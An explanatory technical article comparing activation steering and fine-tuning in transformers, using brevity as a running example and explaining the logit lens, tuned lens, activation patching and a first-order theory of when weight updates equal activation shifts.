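# How steering and fine-tuning act inside transformers: evidence from the logit lens and activation patching

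## Steering, fine-tuning and the parts of a transformer they change

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most current models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similarly built layers. Developers can change a model's behavior after its main training by fine-tuning or steering it. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a particular text. Either method can make a model refuse more requests, agree more with the user or write less. Two models that behave alike after such changes may still differ internally, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside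 neural networks, provides tools for checking whether they do.

Brevity is a useful case because researchers have produced it by both steering and fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) added a single vector to three open reasoning models, of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, to shorten the chain of thought, the working that such a model writes out before its final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning became 67% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The paper also lists training methods that teach a model from concise examples or shorten its reasoning by reinforcement learning. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) seeks shorter output from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by curating the training data. These studies used different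 models and different measures of length, so they show that each method can shorten text but not whether the two work alike inside the model. A direct comparison could start with one chat model that ordinarily answers a simple question in three paragraphs. One team would steer it, and another would fine-tune a copy, until both versions answered in two sentences.

### One token through a transformer

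Suppose a user asks the original model why the sky is blue. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

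Each layer, or block, contains an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the residual stream on entering the block, the computation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out for a standard block comes to two steps:

m = h + Attn(h)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters each component. In both lines, the old vector reappears on the right-hand side because a skip connection carries it past the component unchanged, so the component can only add to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some components do. Steering depends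 on this persistence, since a vector added at one layer remains available to all later layers.

Attention is the part of the block that moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head performs two separable operations. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which tokens the head reads from. For the current position i and another position j, no later than i, the head computes the score

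x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

where x is the normalised residual stream at each position and W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. A softmax function turns the scores for all available positions into attention weights that sum to one. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from those tokens: the head multiplies x_j by W_V and then by W_O, and adds the result at position i in proportion to the attention weight. If the user had written "keep it short", a head could attend from the end of a sentence back to "short" through its QK circuit, and its OV circuit could bring forward information that favours stopping. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the algebra of a single head is the same in a large model.

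The MLP handles each position separately. It projects the residual vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use a gated version, in which one projection of the input controls how much of another projection passes through. Because the MLP is nonlinear, adding the same vector to two different inputs can change its output by different amounts and in different directions, which matters when comparing interventions.

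After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, also called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. One token marks the end of the answer, and a model that starts to give shorter answers has to choose it earlier than before. A component can contribute to this by raising the token's score directly, or by changing the plan of the answer so that less remains to write.

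### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream at one or more layers while the weights stay unchanged. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, write the operation as

h′ = h + αv

where v is the vector and the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way, and α = 0 restores the original model.

The most common way to compute v is to take a difference in means. For the brevity example, a researcher collects short and long answers to the same questions, runs the model on both sets and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. The vector is the average over the short answers minus the average over the long ones. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early version, Activation Addition, which computes the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about love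 and one about hate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. Researchers later automated the collection of pairs. In the persona-vector pipeline that *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes, a language model writes P pairs of contrasting prompts from a definition of the trait, and the researchers apply each pair to Q questions, which gives P × Q differences per layer.

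Two token positions also matter in steering: the one from which researchers extract the vector and the one at which they inject it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for them, though in its main test both are the position just before the answer. Azizi and colleagues extract the vector from the last token of a finished chain of thought and inject it at every step of generation.

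The vector includes any average difference between the two sets of texts, intended or not. Azizi and colleagues had the target model write the verbose chains and GPT-4o write the concise ones, with as much mathematical notation and as little English as possible. Their vector may therefore reflect notation or GPT-4o's style as well as length. Extracting the vector only establishes a correlation between activations and texts. Adding it and finding that the answers get shorter is causal evidence that the vector affects the output, but it doesn't show how.

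Researchers can also train the vector. They write down the desired responses, freeze all the weights, and adjust v by gradient descent until the model assigns those responses a high probability. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such a trained vector with other methods on two Gemma-2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model judged how well each response expressed a given concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, on a combined scale from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA fine-tuning 0.62, difference in means 0.24 and the trained vector 0.03. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but it was tested only on the smaller model and 20 of the 500 concepts. Steering and fine-tuning thus often give different outputs, so asking whether they share an internal route makes most sense for behaviours that both can produce.

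### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + δW, where δW is the change produced by training. To make the chat model brief, a team would collect questions with short answers, measure how improbable each token of those answers is under the model, and adjust the weights to make those tokens more probable. Other forms of fine-tuning use human preferences or a reward instead of example answers. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

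Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix and trains only a small addition to it. The change is a product of two thin matrices:

W becomes W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. For an input x, the altered matrix gives Wx + BAx. The second term is the shift that training added, and it depends on x. A measures x along eight directions, and B converts those eight measurements into a change in the output. An input with no component along any of the eight directions gets no shift from this matrix.

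A steering vector adds the same term, αv, for every prompt and token at which the researcher applies it, whereas a LoRA update adds BAx, which varies from token to token. Kunda and colleagues therefore have to average over a set of inputs to turn LoRA updates into fixed vectors, a step in formally relating weight changes to activation shifts.

Fine-tuning that changes W_Q or W_K alters an attention head's QK circuit, so the head may attend to different tokens even when its input is the same. Changing W_V or W_O alters what the head copies but not that head's attention pattern. A steering vector changes the head's input and leaves all four matrices as they were. Because queries, keys and values are all computed from the residual stream, one added vector can change both the attention pattern and the copied content.

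### Activation adapters

Many papers use "steering" to mean more than adding a fixed vector. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, define it as changing an activation h to h + δh, where δh may depend on h. One form they give is an activation adapter, a small trained two-layer network δh = W₂φ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices and φ is a nonlinear function. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, likewise classify representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains low-rank functions of the activations, as steering.

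Adila and colleagues report that their steering came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average across tasks and models, while training 0.04% as many parameters. They used adapters trained on the task, so their result gives no reason to expect the same of a difference-in-means vector, which cannot adjust to what the input already contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition mainly for ignoring how much of the target behaviour the model already shows in a given context. For example, a fixed brevity vector pushes an answer that would have been one line long as hard as one that would have filled a page, while an adapter can learn to leave the short answer alone.

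ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction. During training, the size of the shift depends on how strongly the text already activates that direction. For the steering test, they instead add the direction at a set strength, as with difference in means. ReFT-r1 scored 0.54 on the scale above, more than twice the 0.24 of difference in means. Adding a fixed vector can therefore work much better than it did for the other vectors if the direction is better chosen.

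### Three meanings of "where"

Researchers often say that an intervention "acts at layer 13", and the phrase can mean three things.

Steering adds a vector at a chosen layer and chosen token positions, and at a chosen point within the layer. Adila and colleagues distinguish three such points: the input of the MLP, its output, and the output of the whole block after the skip connection. The choice of layer also determines how much of the network the vector can affect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds its vector at layer 40 so that half of the network comes after it. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many matrices in many layers rather than acting at a single place.

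"Where" can also mean the layer at which an effect first becomes readable. For example, a team might add a steering vector at layer 13, and researchers might then use the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream partway up the stack, and find that the end-of-answer token first scores highly at layer 24. The vector would have been in the stream since layer 13, but in a form that the output matrix did not translate into stopping. Even in a model that hasn't been steered, the layer where a behaviour becomes readable can differ from the layer where intervening affects it most. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for refusing and complying answers separated visibly at layer 10, which is a correlation in the unsteered model. When they tried vectors at every layer, the causal effect on answers to held-out questions was strongest at layer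 13 and its neighbours.

In the third sense, which is causal, the parts changed are the components that carry the edit's effect to the output. Suppose a head in layer 18 of the steered model reads the shift from layer 13 and writes a vector that raises the end-of-answer score. Dozens of other heads will also compute something different because their input has changed, but without affecting the length of the answer. A researcher can tell them apart by putting one head's original output back into the steered run (activation patching) and checking whether the long answer returns. The components and connections that account for a behaviour are called a circuit. Part of the effect may also bypass all the later heads and MLPs, since the skip connections carry the added vector directly to the output matrix.

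All three senses are harder to apply when the models generate text. Once the brief model writes a different word from the base model, every layer receives different input, including layers below the edit, so a difference in activations partly reflects the difference in the text. An activation difference, the changed model's activation minus the base model's, must therefore be measured at the same layer and on the same token of the same text.

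### Why equal outputs do not show equal computation

Many different computations can produce the same outputs on a test set. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways, one from features that hold up in new settings and the other from a shortcut. Suppose that the steered and the fine-tuned chat models both give two-sentence answers to 500 everyday questions. One of them might raise the end-of-answer score after every full stop, while the other might pick out the main point and leave out the background. Their average lengths agree, and perhaps their accuracy too. A user then asks how to reset a router, which takes nine steps. The first model stops after two steps, and the second lists all nine in few words. The 500 questions did not distinguish the two models, but tracing their computation could have.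 One also cannot tell in advance which mechanism a model has from knowing whether it was steered or fine-tuned.

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to build their steering vectors. Fine-tuning reached high accuracy on 50 held-out questions in the same format. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, the effect of fine-tuning did not carry over to open-ended questions, while the effect of the steering vector did. They suggest that steering may generalise better because it works through representations the model already has. The experiment compared only outputs, so other explanations remain possible. It also used one model and one training recipe, and a different learning rate or more varied training questions might have changed the result for fine-tuning. It does show that success on the multiple-choice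 test did not predict what the fine-tuned model would do in free text.

Finding a vector that changes a behavior does not show how the model normally produces that behavior either. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A single direction in the residual stream can turn refusal on or off, but the model may also represent it in other ways, spread over several layers and components. Likewise, if adding v shortens the imagined chat model's answers, the model responds to that direction, but the fine-tuned copy may have become brief without using it.

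## How the two interventions are traced and compared

To find out whether a steered model and a fine-tuned one produce the same output through the same internal computation, researchers have to take the same measurements on both. They first adjust the two interventions until each changes the behaviour equally strongly. They then run the base, steered and fine-tuned models on identical text, subtract the base model's activations from those of the other two at every layer, and translate the activations into tokens. These steps give correlational evidence. To get causal evidence, researchers then use patching, in which they swap activations between runs and measure how the output changes. Most published studies carry out only some of these steps, on one of the two interventions.

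### Matching the strength and fixing the text

Suppose the brevity vector shortens the chat model's answers by 50% and fine-tuning shortens them by 80%. A larger activation difference in the fine-tuned copy might then reflect only its larger effect on length. A strong intervention can also act through different components than a weak one, because the layers are nonlinear. The researcher therefore adjusts the steering strength α, and picks a training checkpoint or rescales the LoRA update, until the steered and fine-tuned models give answers of the same length on held-out questions. Accuracy and fluency should match as well, since a vector can shorten answers by damaging the model's grammar.

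No single value of α works everywhere. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried multipliers from 0.5 to 64 on vectors built from attention-head outputs. The best range differed between models, and the best layer for adding the vector also varied widely. Researchers therefore have to search for a suitable multiplier and layer for each model and behaviour.

The researcher feeds all three models the same answer, token by token, and records each model's next-token predictions. The choice of answer affects the result, because the brief models would not have written the base model's long answer, and the base model would not have written a short one. Testing both kinds of answer and reporting the results separately shows whether a finding depends on the text. Some steering studies also adapt patching to whole steered responses.

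### Activation differences by layer

If the researcher adds a steering vector αv at layer 13, the activation difference is zero at every earlier layer, which serves as a check that the texts are identical. At layer 13 the difference equals αv. After that, it is αv plus the changes in the outputs of the later attention and MLP layers.

A fine-tuned model has no αv term, but its components can change their outputs for two reasons. Let F_k be the combined output of the attention and MLP parts of layer k and h_k the residual stream that enters it, with a prime for the fine-tuned model. Then

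F′_k(h′_k) − F_k(h_k) = [F′_k(h′_k) − F_k(h′_k)] + [F_k(h′_k) − F_k(h_k)]

A layer's output in a fine-tuned model can differ from the original for two reasons. Training may have changed the layer's own weights, and earlier layers may have altered its input, to which even the old weights would respond differently. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so only the response to altered input occurs. A large activation difference at layer 20 of a fine-tuned model may therefore come entirely from weights that training changed at layer 5.

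Researchers usually compare the steered and fine-tuned differences by their length and by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A cosine of 0.9 at layer 20 would mean that both interventions had moved the residual stream in almost the same direction at that point in the text. But later layers might be affected only by the small part that differs, so even a high cosine doesn't show that the shared part causes the change in the model's output.

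### Reading activations as tokens

A difference vector holds thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. The logit lens, which dates from a 2020 analysis of GPT-2, turns an activation into token scores. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the residual stream's additive structure. The final scores are

W_U · norm(h_ℓ + the outputs of all later layers)

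where h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, W_U is the output matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Setting the later outputs to zero gives

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

To compare two runs, a researcher applies the logit lens to each and subtracts one set of scores from the other. Applying the lens to the difference between the two runs' activation vectors gives a different result, because the lens's normalisation step rescales each vector separately.

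On GPT-2, the logit lens's readings approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues found the lens unreliable on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits. Subtracting the base model's reading at the same layer removes part of this bias, but it can't recover information that the lens fails to decode.

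Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues train the lens parameters A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output, with the model's weights frozen. This corrects for differences in how layers represent the same information. A comparison with fine-tuning should use a single lens for all the models, because separately trained lenses could introduce differences of their own. To test whether this is possible, they trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna did, and on chat data they found no significant difference. These results suggest that one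 lens can work across ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't establish that it works on activations that a strong steering vector has pushed outside their usual range.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it may show the eventual answer at a layer before the model has finished computing it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps more often than the logit lens does. The layer at which an effect appears therefore depends partly on the choice of lens.

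The Jacobian lens, a more recent readout from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), replaces the learned map with an average sensitivity:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The derivative measures how a small change at position t and layer ℓ alters the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′, and it is averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. Because the average includes later positions, the readout can contain words the model may write later. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readout, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. A brevity intervention that changes the plan of an answer might appear in this readout even when the next-token scores look normal. The readout is noisy in roughly the first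 third of the model, and the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

A fourth method uses the model itself as the decoder. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) copies an activation from the text under study into a run on a separate prompt that encourages the model to put it into words. One such prompt shows a few tokens repeated ("cat → cat; hello → hello") and ends with a placeholder, where the activation is inserted. In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this predicted the model's next token better than the logit and tuned lenses from layer 10 upwards. All the methods did poorly in the first ten layers. If the base model decodes the activations of all three runs, differences in the descriptions can't come from using different decoders. But the layers after the insertion may still add information, and the inserted activation may be unlike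 anything the model normally receives at that point.

These readouts can suggest where to intervene, but none of them tests whether the model under study used the information they decode. This is true even of the Jacobian lens, which builds in average causal effects.

### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a component's activation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual method. Researchers run a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the answer changes from Rome back to Paris, that component carried information that matters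 for the answer.

Activation patching can compare two runs on the same text, one with steering or fine-tuning and one without. Copying a component's activations from the base run into the changed run tests whether that component's change is necessary for the effect, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two directions are not symmetric, and a component can pass one test and fail the other. Fine-tuning can also make the results harder to interpret, because the layers that receive a copied activation may have different weights from those in the model that produced it.

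Let m be the chosen output measure, usually a logit difference. The normalised score is

(m_patched − m_base) / (m_intervened − m_base)

The score is the share of the effect that survives when researchers restore base activations in the changed run, or the share they reproduce when they insert changed activations into the base run. Zhang and Nanda normalise in the same way, so that 1 means full recovery. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses the opposite orientation, where 1 means the patch removed the whole preference. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1 because a component may oppose the effect. If the intervention barely changed m, the denominator is close to zero and the score means little.

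The same formula gives the faithfulness of a circuit. The researcher restores everything outside the proposed circuit to its base value and computes the share of the effect that remains.

*Path patching.* An ordinary patch to a head changes the input of every later component. Path patching isolates one connection. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can swap a single term in a later component's input,

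input ← input − (sender's changed output) + (sender's base output)

while all the other components continue to receive the changed output. This might show, for instance, that a head in layer 18 shortens answers only by way of an MLP in layer 24. Zhang and Nanda's results illustrate why the extra precision helps. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, earlier researchers had identified three main heads that copy the name to the output. Patching whole heads one at a time detected at most one of them under probability or logit difference. Zhang and Nanda conclude that recovering the full circuit also takes path patching and inspection by hand.

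*Attribution patching.* A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and patching them separately takes 1,024 runs per text. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one changed run, one base run and one backward pass that computes gradients:

change in m ≈ (a_base − a_changed) · ∇_a m

Here a is a component's activation and ∇_a m is the gradient of m with respect to it in the changed run. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using gradient methods like this one to rank components first, then running actual patches on the leading candidates.

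The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, and it can be badly wrong when m does not. Suppose a component's activation is a single number a, and m = a². If the base value is 0 and the changed value is 2, restoring the base value lowers m by 4. The gradient at 2 is 4, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 predicts a drop of 8. The gradient at 0 is 0, which predicts no drop. Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient at points between the two values. The average here is 2, which gives the correct drop of 4. For a single component, the method approaches the true patching effect as the number of points grows. Moving many components between their two values together saves computation, but the scores then no longer equal the effects of patching each one separately.

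### A worked example

In this example, with numbers invented for illustration, a 32-layer chat model has just finished the second sentence of an answer. The measure is the score of the end-of-answer token minus the score of the token that would begin a third sentence. This difference is −2 in the base model, so the model tends to continue. Steering at layer 13 and fine-tuning each raise it to +3, so they have the same effect on this measure at this token.

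The researcher then restores base activations in each changed run. In the steered run, restoring the attention outputs in every layer leaves +2.5, a score of (2.5 + 2) / 5 = 0.9, so the patch removes 10% of the effect. In the fine-tuned run, the same patch leaves −1, a score of 0.2, so it removes 80% of the effect. The table also shows the results of this test for the MLPs.

| Outputs restored to base values | Steered: logit difference | Steered: effect lost | Fine-tuned: logit difference | Fine-tuned: effect lost |
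|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 0% | +3 | 0% |
| All attention | +2.5 | 10% | −1 | 80% |
| All MLPs | +0.5 | 50% | +1 | 40% |
| Both | 0 | 60% | −2 | 100% |

In the steered run, restoring both the attention and MLP outputs leaves only the added vector's direct route to the output matrix, which accounts for the remaining 40% of the effect. If fine-tuning left the embeddings, final normalisation and output matrix unchanged, restoring both in the fine-tuned run makes the residual stream identical to the base model's, so the effect must vanish. The two models agree at this token, but changes in attention matter much more in the fine-tuned one. The result doesn't identify which heads are responsible. One way to start separating the QK circuits from the OV circuits would be to hold those heads' attention weights at their base values while letting the copied content change.

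Suppose the researcher had relied on the logit lens instead. The lens's logit difference crosses zero at layer 19 in the steered run and at layer 27 in the fine-tuned run. The later crossing isn't evidence that fine-tuning acts late in the network, because the lens can miss a change made in an earlier layer. In a simplified case without normalisation, the residual stream consists of two numbers, p and q, which start at −2 and 0, and the output matrix computes the logit difference from p alone. In the fine-tuned model, an attention head in layer 12 adds 5 to q. The lens reading stays at −2 because p has not changed. In layer 27, an MLP adds q to p, and the reading jumps to +3.

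Restoring the base output of either the head in layer 12 or the MLP in layer 27 brings the final value back to −2, so both components cause the change. The lens shows no change before layer 27, so it reveals only the MLP's effect. The lens can also show an early effect that makes no difference to the final value, if a later layer cancels it or other components would have produced it anyway.

### Errors in patching and how to reduce them

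**Backup components.** A small effect from a single patch doesn't show that a component is unused, because another component may do the same work. For example, if two heads each write enough to end the answer, restoring one might remove only 5% of the effect, while restoring both might remove 70%. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem in models with redundancy, where replacing clean activations with corrupted ones tends to miss important neurons. To account for backups, researchers can restore components in groups. They can also insert each changed component into the base run, where its backup is not active.

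Some methods put activations into the model that no real text would produce. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens, and replacing those tokens with similar ones. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in importance around the MLPs of layer 16, but token replacement did not. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, noise made one early head appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that the head helps. Its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, which suggests that the corruption disrupted the mechanism under study.

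Setting an activation to zero carries a similar risk, according to the *reward-lens* documentation. Patching activations between base and changed runs on the same text avoids both noise and zeros, but it still creates mixtures that neither model would produce alone, such as base attention outputs alongside steered MLP outputs. A control patch of the same size in a random direction helps show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the model at all.

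The measured effect of a patch depends on the scale. In the worked example, restoring attention removed 10% of the steering effect on the logit-difference scale. If the two tokens were the only options, the probability of stopping would be 12% in the base model and 95% in the steered one. The patch would lower it to 92%, removing just over 3% of the effect on the probability scale. The same change in logit difference moves probability less near 0 and 1 than near the middle, so probability can hide a real change at the extremes and exaggerate one in between.

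Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it detects components that work against the answer. In the name-completion test with token replacement, it detected both known opposing heads, while probability detected one. But the logit difference can also rise because the continuing token's logit falls, even if the ending token's logit does not rise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using several measures, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

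Patching results depend on the prompt and the token position. A head that reads the instruction "keep it short" can't matter in a prompt without that instruction, and the components that end an answer after its second sentence may do nothing in the middle of the first. Repeating the patches over many questions, at matched positions, shows whether a route is common to many prompts or specific to one.

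**Interactions.** In the fine-tuned run of the example, the attention patch removed 80% of the effect and the MLP patch removed 40%, for a total of 120%. The attention changes alone therefore produced 60% of the effect, and the MLP changes alone produced 20%. The remaining 20% needed both, as would happen if the attention layers brought forward information that an MLP then converted into a stopping score. Each patch removes this shared 20%, so adding the two losses counts it twice.

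Backups cause the opposite error, making the separate losses add up to less than the joint loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* reports that most patching effects do add up when measured in logits, so large interactions may be the exception, but they do occur. Zhang and Nanda found a more pronounced peak when they patched several neighbouring MLP layers together than when they summed the effects of single layers. The direct remedy is to run the joint patch, as in the last row of the table, and compare its effect with the sum.

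### Whether the findings carry over between models

A result from one model may not hold for others. Da Silva and colleagues tested how far steering methods based on the logit lens and activation patching generalise, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared outputs with and without each method, which tests the causal effect of steering but does not establish whether the lens and patching described any one model correctly.

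Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa, a method that uses the logit lens to try to make answers more factual. DoLa compares the final token probabilities with those the lens gives at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown. It is based on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, but Llama 2 7B stayed at 29% and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. Most of the ten models tested gained little or nothing. The likely reason is that, in the models whose lens readings were plotted, correct and incorrect answers both had low probability until they rose at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer added little information.

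For activation patching, the researchers compressed a task into a vector in two ways. They took each vector from prompts with worked examples, such as pairs of countries and capitals, and applied it to a prompt without any. A function vector adds the average outputs of the attention heads that patching had ranked highest. A task vector replaces the residual stream at one layer with an activation from the example prompt, so it is strictly a patch rather than a steering vector.

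Across 11 tasks, *Steering off Course* reports how often a vector reached at least 90% of the accuracy that the same model achieved with five examples in the prompt. Function vectors with default settings reached this threshold in 20% of model-task combinations. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%, and the figure for task vectors was 35%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers kept the best setting for each combination.

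The number of heads needed also varied. The original work on function vectors found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector for capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. On average, function vectors did better in post-trained models, while task vectors did worse.

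Da Silva and colleagues found no consistent architectural explanation for the variation. They could not rule out training data or other parts of the training process as causes, because no two families differed in only one respect. Most of the tasks were also word pairs with short answers, which are very different from a behaviour such as brevity. Still, the variation is wide enough that it is unsafe to trace steering in one model family and fine-tuning in another, then attribute the difference to the interventions. Both interventions should start from the same base model, and a claim about steering or fine-tuning in general needs the comparison repeated across several families.

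## Theory: when a weight update equals an activation shift

On any single text, some activation shift reproduces the effect of fine-tuning exactly. It is the activation difference between the fine-tuned and base models at a chosen layer:

δh_oracle = h_FT − h_base

Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' residual streams at a layer to the base model's stream reproduces the fine-tuned stream at that layer. Adila and colleagues call this difference the oracle. Computing it requires the fine-tuned model, and it can differ at every token, so it doesn't show that a simpler shift would work. The theoretical question is which weight changes a steering vector or an activation adapter can match.

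### A gated MLP to first order

Adila and colleagues begin with one gated MLP. It has two input matrices, W_g for the gate and W_u for the values that the gate controls, and an output matrix W_d. For an input h,

a_g = W_g h and a_u = W_u h

m = φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u

MLP(h) = W_d m

where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each number and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a_g and a_u change slightly, the product rule gives the change in m:

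Δm ≈ φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ Δa_g + φ(a_g) ⊙ Δa_u

This is a first-order approximation, which leaves out the products of two small changes.

Steering before the MLP shifts h by Δh and keeps the weights. That changes a_g by W_g Δh and a_u by W_u Δh, so the output changes by

Δ_steer ≈ W_d [φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

Fine-tuning keeps h and changes the three matrices. Now a_g changes by (ΔW_g)h and a_u by (ΔW_u)h, and the output matrix itself is different:

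Δ_FT ≈ W_d [φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + (ΔW_d) m

The expressions in square brackets have the same form. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in the steering formula, because it comes from a change in how the MLP writes its result to the residual stream. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can account for fine-tuning updates that steering before it cannot.

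### Whether one input shift can replace two matrix updates

Even without (ΔW_d)m, the match is harder than the similar formulas suggest. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier blog post on the same work, state what the shift would have to satisfy:

W_g Δh ≈ (ΔW_g) h

W_u Δh ≈ (ΔW_u) h

A single vector Δh has to meet both conditions. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and an MLP width of 14,336, they amount to 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which usually have no solution. They do have one if training changed the matrices by ΔW_g = W_g M and ΔW_u = W_u M for the same matrix M. Then Δh = Mh is an exact solution, since (W_g + W_g M)h = W_g(h + Mh). But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the two updates share an M.

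The conditions are stricter than necessary, however, because only the output has to match. Suppose h is a single positive number, φ is ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) and all three weights are 1. The MLP returns h². If training raises W_g to 1.2, the output becomes 1.2h². Shifting the input by 0.1h instead gives (1.1h)² = 1.21h², which is almost the same. Yet this shift changes a_g by only half as much as training did, and it also changes a_u, which training did not change.

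Raising W_d to 1.2 instead of W_g also gives 1.2h², so the same input shift nearly reproduces a change in the output matrix. More generally, the steering formula has the form A(h)Δh, where A(h) is a square matrix that depends on the input. If A(h) is invertible, we can choose a Δh to produce any small change in the output at that token, including (ΔW_d)m. The missing term therefore makes a match impossible only when shifting the input cannot move the MLP's output in the required direction. For example, if the original W_d writes only to the first coordinate of the residual stream and training makes it write to the second as well, no shift of the original MLP's input will make it write to the second.

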